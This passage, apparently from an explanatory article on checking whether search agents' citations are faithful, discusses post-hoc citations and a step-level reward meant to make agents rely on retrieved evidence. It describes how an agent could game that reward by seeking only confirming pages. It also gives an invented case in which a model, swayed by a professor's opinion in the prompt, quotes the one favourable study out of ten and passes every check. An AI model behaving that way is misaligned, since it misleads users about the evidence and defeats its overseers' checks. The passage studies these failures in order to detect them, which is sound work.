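Only R-Search's higher rate on RAGTruth differed significantly from the original model's. Rewarding right answers therefore didn't noticeably improve citations, though the study could reliably detect only differences of about 7 points or more. The agents were also tested on fixed passages, whereas in training they had searched for their own.

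These rates don't directly measure the share of citations that a model added after the fact. Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge that the altered passage contains words from the claim, so citing it might count as following the instructions. They did not check a sample by hand to see how often this explanation fits. The rates could also be too low, because a citation that stays in place may still have been added after the fact.

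### Whether the model left out contrary evidence

A checker that sees only the cited passages can't tell what the model left out. To find omissions, a person or another model needs to read everything the model retrieved and preferably run a separate search, since a model can avoid contrary evidence by never looking for it.

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Information Policy Optimization for Search Agents*, describe search agents that decide on an answer from memory and search only to confirm it. Their remedy rewards each step of m tokens for depending on what the agent has just retrieved:

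score = (1/m) × [ln Pr(step | evidence visible) − ln Pr(step | evidence hidden)]

They report that this makes reasoning from memory less common. A step that ignores the search results would score near zero. But "this page confirms my answer" also becomes more probable when the page is visible, so an agent could earn the reward by searching for pages that agree with it. The score has no term for evidence that the agent saw but didn't mention.

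An invented case shows how a model could pass every earlier check. A user asks whether a supplement improves sleep, and the prompt includes a professor's opinion that it does. The model settles on "yes" before retrieving ten studies. Nine found no effect, and one found that participants slept 20 minutes longer. The model quotes that study accurately and answers "yes, by about 20 minutes".

The professor's opinion determined which study the model quoted, but the answer still passes the checks. A program finds the quotation in the study, and a judge agrees that it supports the claim. Removing the study makes the answer less probable because the figure came from it. The answer also follows from the trace, so mediation holds.

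Finding one such study is easy. If the supplement does nothing and each study has a 20% chance of reporting a benefit anyway, the probability that at least one of ten independent studies does so is

1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.89

A developer who suspected that the professor's line had influenced which study the model quoted could remove the line and see whether the model still quoted the same one. A more general precaution is to have one model summarise all ten studies without seeing the professor's opinion, and have a second model answer from the summary alone. The opinion then couldn't influence the choice of evidence, though the first model might still favour studies that agree with what it learned in pretraining.
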